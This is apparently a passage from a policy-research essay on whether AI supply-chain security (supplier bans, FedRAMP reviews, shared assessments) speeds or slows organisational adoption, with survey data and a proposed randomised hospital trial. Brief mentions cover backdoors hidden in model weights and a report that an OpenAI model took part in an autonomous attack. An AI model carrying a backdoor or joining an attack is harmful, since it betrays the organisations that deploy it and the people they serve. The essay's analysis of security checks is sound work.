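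Banning suppliers by name also requires a reliable way to trace which models a product was built on. An American company released Composer 2 without at first disclosing that it had built it on Kimi, a Chinese model. A buyer that banned Chinese suppliers by name could have bought it without noticing. A buyer worried about a backdoor in the weights needs to exclude models derived from the banned suppliers' models too. The model's origin matters much less to a buyer worried about data going to China, which needs to know who runs the servers.

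The dispute over Anthropic shows how politics can enter a security decision. Critics of the decision can point out that the government found no malicious code, backdoor or foreign control. They can also cite Anthropic's argument in court that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. Supporters see the supplier's control over the product as the danger. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a military buyer faces uncertainty if a critical supplier can restrict lawful uses of its technology.

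That is a real risk for a buyer, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits, and hospitals and banks face it too when a supplier changes its terms. But it is a contract risk, and the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier, without telling other companies which models to use. The label "supply-chain risk" also covers sabotage, so an adopter that sees it can't tell whether to search its systems for malicious code or reread its contract.

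A buyer that excludes a supplier should record the specific concern, the evidence for it and what would resolve it. If the concern is that the service stores requests in a country whose government can demand them, the supplier could address it by, for example, letting the buyer run the model on its own servers. If the buyer records only "Chinese model", the supplier doesn't know what to fix and the next reviewer can't tell whether the reason still applies.

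## Does securing the supply chain speed up adoption or slow it down?

Governments and suppliers often present security as a way to speed up AI adoption. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced a priority route for AI services through FedRAMP, which it runs. Its deputy administrator said the new process removes "the historic blockers" that kept innovative companies from selling to government (GSA, 2025). When ChatGPT Enterprise won approval, OpenAI (2026) similarly wrote that public servants shouldn't have to wait for secure access to advanced AI.

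The argument is that security builds trust and trust brings adoption. It rests on four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Organisations hold back from AI because they worry about suppliers' models, data and software.
2. Security controls reduce that risk.
3. Organisations can see that the risk has fallen.
4. They then adopt AI that they would otherwise have refused or delayed.

If any of these is false, better security may still be worth having, but it won't increase adoption.

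### What holds organisations back

In official surveys, firms cite a lack of skills much more often than security concerns as a reason for not using AI. Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), from Germany's federal statistics office, covers firms that had considered AI in 2024 but weren't using it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* gives similar 2025 figures for the whole EU from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK* covers small firms that use software of any kind.

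| Survey | Most common obstacle listed | Data protection or security | Law and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destatis, Germany | Lack of knowledge, 71% | 53% | 58% |
| BCCI, EU | Lack of expertise, 70% | 53% | 54% |
| YouGov, UK | Reliability and accuracy, 65% | 51% | 33% |

Data protection looks like a much smaller obstacle as a share of all firms, including those already using AI and those that have never considered it. Euronews (2026) reports an analysis of Eurostat data in which 7.95% of European businesses said data protection concerns kept them from using AI. If these concerns were the only obstacle for all these firms, and better security removed them completely, adoption would rise by about eight percentage points. The real effect would be smaller because many firms named several obstacles.

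Even that overstates what supply-chain security could do, because data protection is a different concern. A firm may worry about breaking privacy law with a model that is genuine. None of the reasons in the German survey mentions suppliers, so a firm that feared a tampered model had no obvious answer to choose.

*AI Adoption Research*, a study for the UK government's technology department (DSIT), gives more direct evidence against the first claim. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and later spoke to 100 of them at length. Firms most often named data security and accuracy as challenges in using AI safely, but most said that their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. Firms that had not adopted AI most often said that they saw no need for it or lacked the skills.

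Those averages may hide a minority of firms for which trust is decisive. Few firms named ethical concerns as an obstacle compared with the number that named skills, but 80% of those that did called them significant, the highest figure for any obstacle. The study also left out health, education, public administration and defence, where a bad model could do the most harm and organisations may well be more cautious than the firms studied.

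In the Oxford and Plexal white paper's survey, 78% of the 18 respondents, or about 14 people, said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 52% to 94% (95% interval). The same interval for the 28% who had changed vendors is 10% to 53%.

Plexal and GCSCC surveyed people ahead of a workshop on AI supply-chain risks, so the respondents were not a random sample. The list of participating organisations includes technology suppliers such as Microsoft, Cisco and Fortinet, and some organisations gave more than one answer. The result on vendors is also weak evidence of how much AI is in use, since a firm that switches suppliers is still an adopter. At most, it suggests that trust can affect whom an organisation buys from.

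Surveys of security staff find more concern about suppliers. ITPro's *Supply chain and AI security in the spotlight for cyber leaders* reports a survey in which the top supply-chain risk was the inability to assure the integrity of outside products and services. In Docker's *Securing the Software Supply Chain in the Age of AI*, 40% of 400 professionals in North America ranked AI as the top risk to their software supply chain. Docker sells software for building and securing applications, so it benefits when buyers worry. Neither result shows that anyone postponed an AI project, since a security officer can rank AI as the top risk while their company adopts it as fast as it can.

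### Can adopters see the reduction in risk?

Some controls clearly reduce risk. For example, installing only packages with approved hashes would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. The benefit of others, such as scanning a very large model for backdoors, is unknown. An adopter can't observe the attacks that a control prevents, so it has to judge both kinds by signatures, inventories and certificates.

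Such evidence can be misleading. ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud office software for sensitive government data. In 2020 the reviewers asked for diagrams of how the product encrypts data moving between servers. They never got the detail they wanted, and in late 2024 an internal report described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because agencies were already using it.

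Microsoft had hired the outside firms that assessed GCC High. According to a former reviewer, two of them told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get complete information. One of them, Kratos, says it stands by its official assessment. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. GSA didn't answer questions about the product but says the programme now has stronger oversight.

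In this case adoption led to approval, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The Justice Department deployed GCC High in 2020, other agencies and defence companies followed, and by the time the reviewers decided, the product was hard to reject. An agency that saw only the approval would have trusted the product more than the reviewers did.

### Approval times before and after FedRAMP's reform

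FedRAMP provides some of the best evidence from behaviour because it publishes its approval times and changed its process in 2025. Under the traditional route, Rev. 5, a supplier prepares documents that can run to thousands of pages, hires an assessor and finds a sponsoring agency. The new route, FedRAMP 20x, requires no sponsor. The supplier shows how its existing practices meet a set of security indicators, and software checks much of the evidence.

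GSA (2025) says that its reforms, including 20x, cut the time for an authorisation from over a year to about five weeks. The published times measure different things:

| Time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over a year, at times nearly two | Final authorisation in late 2024 |
| Under five weeks | FedRAMP's typical review of a package that an agency had approved, July 2025 |
| Under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review under Rev. 5, September 2025 |
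| About 15 weeks | From the opening of the second 20x pilot to its first approvals, March 2026 |

The five-week review time in FedRAMP (2025) excludes the supplier's preparation and the sponsoring agency's own assessment. New suppliers had expected the whole process to take two to three years. The 15-week figure comes from dates in FedRAMP (2026), a review of the pilot. It applies to a first group of three suppliers that had already passed an earlier pilot. Each also spent five or six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting its evidence.

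The new route, 20x, can't explain most of the improvement. FedRAMP (2025) counts 131 authorisations under Rev. 5 and only 13 under 20x in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It had started the year with a backlog of nearly 90 services and a plan to complete 50. From December 2024, it assigned almost all its staff to the backlog. Its board also changed the purpose of the final review from trying to eliminate every risk to checking that agencies have the information to weigh a risk.

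More staff or a narrower review would each have shortened the wait without new technology, though a narrower review may also find fewer problems. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme, with about two dozen employees left, is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA disputes this. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the faults found in services approved before and after the change.

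### From approval to use

In the same fiscal year, agencies reused existing FedRAMP reviews to issue 350 approvals, or about 2.7 for every new Rev. 5 authorisation. FedRAMP doesn't give the previous year's figure alongside this one, so we can't tell from it whether faster reviews increased reuse.

A quicker central review can also move the delay to the buyers. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reported that most federal agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package as of May 2026. FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, said that many officials who approve systems didn't know how to evaluate one. Three AI services had completed only the 20x review, so any agency that wanted them had to learn how to evaluate a 20x package.

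OpenAI announced its FedRAMP approval on 27 April 2026. On 22 November, FedRAMP's marketplace page, linked from the announcement, showed one authorisation letter from an agency. That number may well understate real use. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that FedRAMP believes agencies use 20x services widely but lacks the data to show it. Without those data, nobody can say how much adoption the faster approvals produced.

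Security incidents don't always slow adoption either. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to federal agencies in August, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous attack. This shows that OpenAI was willing to offer the models and that the approval allowed it, but not how many agencies accepted.

Official figures reported by the law firm CMS (2026) show that the share of British firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) finds that Australian organisations are adopting AI while their confidence and trust lag behind. Adoption can evidently grow without much trust. With more trust, it might have grown faster or gone deeper. Only 10% of the British adopters used AI extensively, though a shortage of skills could explain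 that just as well.

### What checks cost

Reviews delay new products and can also delay repairs. In 2023, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software suppliers, said that a significant change to a FedRAMP-approved service took 4 to 12 months to clear. The group wants lighter rules, but FedRAMP quotes it in an account of the program's problems and agrees that requests for such changes had become a bottleneck across government. If an update fixes a security flaw, a slow review leaves customers exposed for longer.

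The costs also favour large suppliers. A big company can spread the cost of an assessor and a documentation team over many contracts, while a start-up has to pay before it has any government revenue. Thompson called the need for a sponsor a barrier for many suppliers, because the first agency has to do a lot of work on everyone else's behalf. FedRAMP also says its rules pushed suppliers to build separate government versions of their services, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

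In DSIT's survey, 36% of large businesses used AI, compared with 14% of the smallest. Security worries don't seem to explain the gap, at least in Germany. Among German firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 57% of large ones and 53% of small ones cited data protection as a concern. That comparison leaves out firms that had never considered AI, and small firms may be more likely to be in that group.

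Strict checks can also drive staff to unapproved tools. Plexal and GCSCC report that employees tend to bypass security policies in favour of speed or innovation, though the evidence again comes from a workshop and doesn't include a count. Surveys of managers are a poor way to measure unapproved use. DSIT warns that its own survey can't detect it, because interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology.

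Suppose a hospital takes six months to approve a tool for summarising notes, and meanwhile ten of its doctors paste notes into chatbots on their personal accounts. The hospital would record none of them as users, even though they are using AI without the protection of its firewall, registry or contract. The slow approval would have lowered measured adoption while increasing the risk to patients.

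### Making checks cheaper

Organisations with similar needs can share the work. If n organisations each spend F hours on a full review, the total is nF. If one of them does the full review and each then spends r hours on a local check, the total is

F + nr

In a hypothetical example, a full review takes 100 hours and a local check takes 20. If ten hospitals share one full review and each does its own local check, they spend 300 hours in total instead of the 1,000 needed for ten full reviews. Each hospital still needs the local check because its notes may differ from those of other hospitals. Sharing is especially useful to a small clinic that could never spare 100 hours for a full review.

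A shared review also carries a risk, because any fault it misses reaches everyone who relies on it. When each organisation tests a model alone, some may catch a fault that others miss. Shared reviewers therefore need to be independent of the supplier. The organisations that use the review could split the assessor's fee, which would remove the conflict of interest that FedRAMP has tried to manage through private conversations. Those organisations should also get the full findings, including what the assessor couldn't establish.

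Clear requirements also save time. Microsoft complained about the diagrams because nobody had defined an acceptable one. FedRAMP's review of the 20x pilot suggests the new route hasn't fully solved this, since assessors still weren't sure how deeply to test. It also found that reviews went faster when suppliers explained the purpose of each piece of evidence and defined in advance what would count as a failure.

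Requirements can also increase with the sensitivity of the system. FedRAMP now has four certification classes. Class A, for newcomers, accepts existing reports such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. Classes B and C roughly match the old low and moderate levels, and Class D, for the most sensitive systems, requires the deepest assessment. FedRAMP (2026) says suppliers can increase their investment as agencies' interest grows. This lets a small company find out whether it has customers before it pays for a full assessment.

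This helps least with the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Class D still requires an agency sponsor, and for systems whose failure could kill people, Rev. 5 was the only route as of May 2026. FedRAMP had planned to open a 20x pilot for these systems by September 2026, but FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) puts the new date between October 2026 and March 2027. Thompson has said that 20x may never fully suit them, because many depend on physical data centres and 20x was built for services that run in somebody else's cloud.

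An adopter can apply the same idea internally. It could approve one hosted tool within days for work that involves no confidential data, and keep the full procedure for patient records or systems that can act on their own. Staff would then have less reason to look for an unapproved tool.

### Fast adoption and reliable adoption

Most of these figures measure whether or how soon an organisation starts to use AI, not whether the service keeps working after a bad update, a security breach or a supplier's withdrawal. Making adoption reliable enough to survive such events can require different steps from making it fast.

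Suppose that two clinics want the same tool. One starts in January without any checks. If its supplier fails during the year, it loses four months while it finds and tests another. The other clinic spends two months on checks and on trying out a second supplier, and would lose only a week, or about 0.25 months. If p is the chance of a failure during the year, the expected months of use are

- without checks: 12 − 4p
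- with checks: 10 − 0.25p

The two are equal when p is about 0.53, so the checks save time overall only if a failure is more likely than not. If the clinic can do them in two weeks, that threshold falls to about 0.13. The numbers are again invented, but they illustrate why the length of a check matters so much, and why a manager who looks at one year of use may reasonably skip a long one.

This calculation leaves out the harm a failure causes. The theft of patient records can do far more damage than four months without a summarising tool, and preventing such harm, more than any gain in speed, is the main reason to check. The calculation also leaves out later years, when the second clinic still benefits from its preparation at little extra cost.

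Some measures help with both kinds of adoption. An organisation with its own test set can approve a new model or move to another supplier sooner. The 76 days' notice that OpenAI proposed for Cursor is enough for a company with tests ready, but perhaps too little for one that has to write them first.

### A study that could separate cause from coincidence

None of these surveys and programme reports compares similar organisations that differ only in the security evidence they received. Within a year, FedRAMP changed its staff, its standard of review and its process, while the models were improving and the White House was pressing agencies to use them. Any of these factors could have caused an increase in adoption over that period.

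A randomised trial could provide better evidence. Researchers would offer the same secured tool to about 200 hospitals, at the same price and with the same training. A randomly chosen half would immediately receive a shared test report and an approval they could reuse. The rest would review the tool themselves and receive the report a year later. Every hospital would have the same protection from the start, so the trial would not put any patients at extra risk.

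The number of hospitals follows from the size of the effect. Suppose that 40% of hospitals would adopt the tool within a year without the report (p) and 60% with it (q). With m as the average of the two, each group needs about

n ≈ (1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)² ≈ 97

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more hospitals, as would assigning all the hospitals in a region to the same group to stop neighbours from sharing the report.

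Before the trial, each hospital would say what was keeping it from adopting the tool. If the trust argument is right, the report should make the most difference to hospitals that named concerns about the supplier, and little to those that lacked staff or saw no need for the tool. The researchers would record how long approval took, how many staff still used the tool after a year, and how many used unapproved tools. They could estimate unapproved use from anonymous questionnaires and network records. They would also stage a supplier outage and time how long each hospital took to restore the service.
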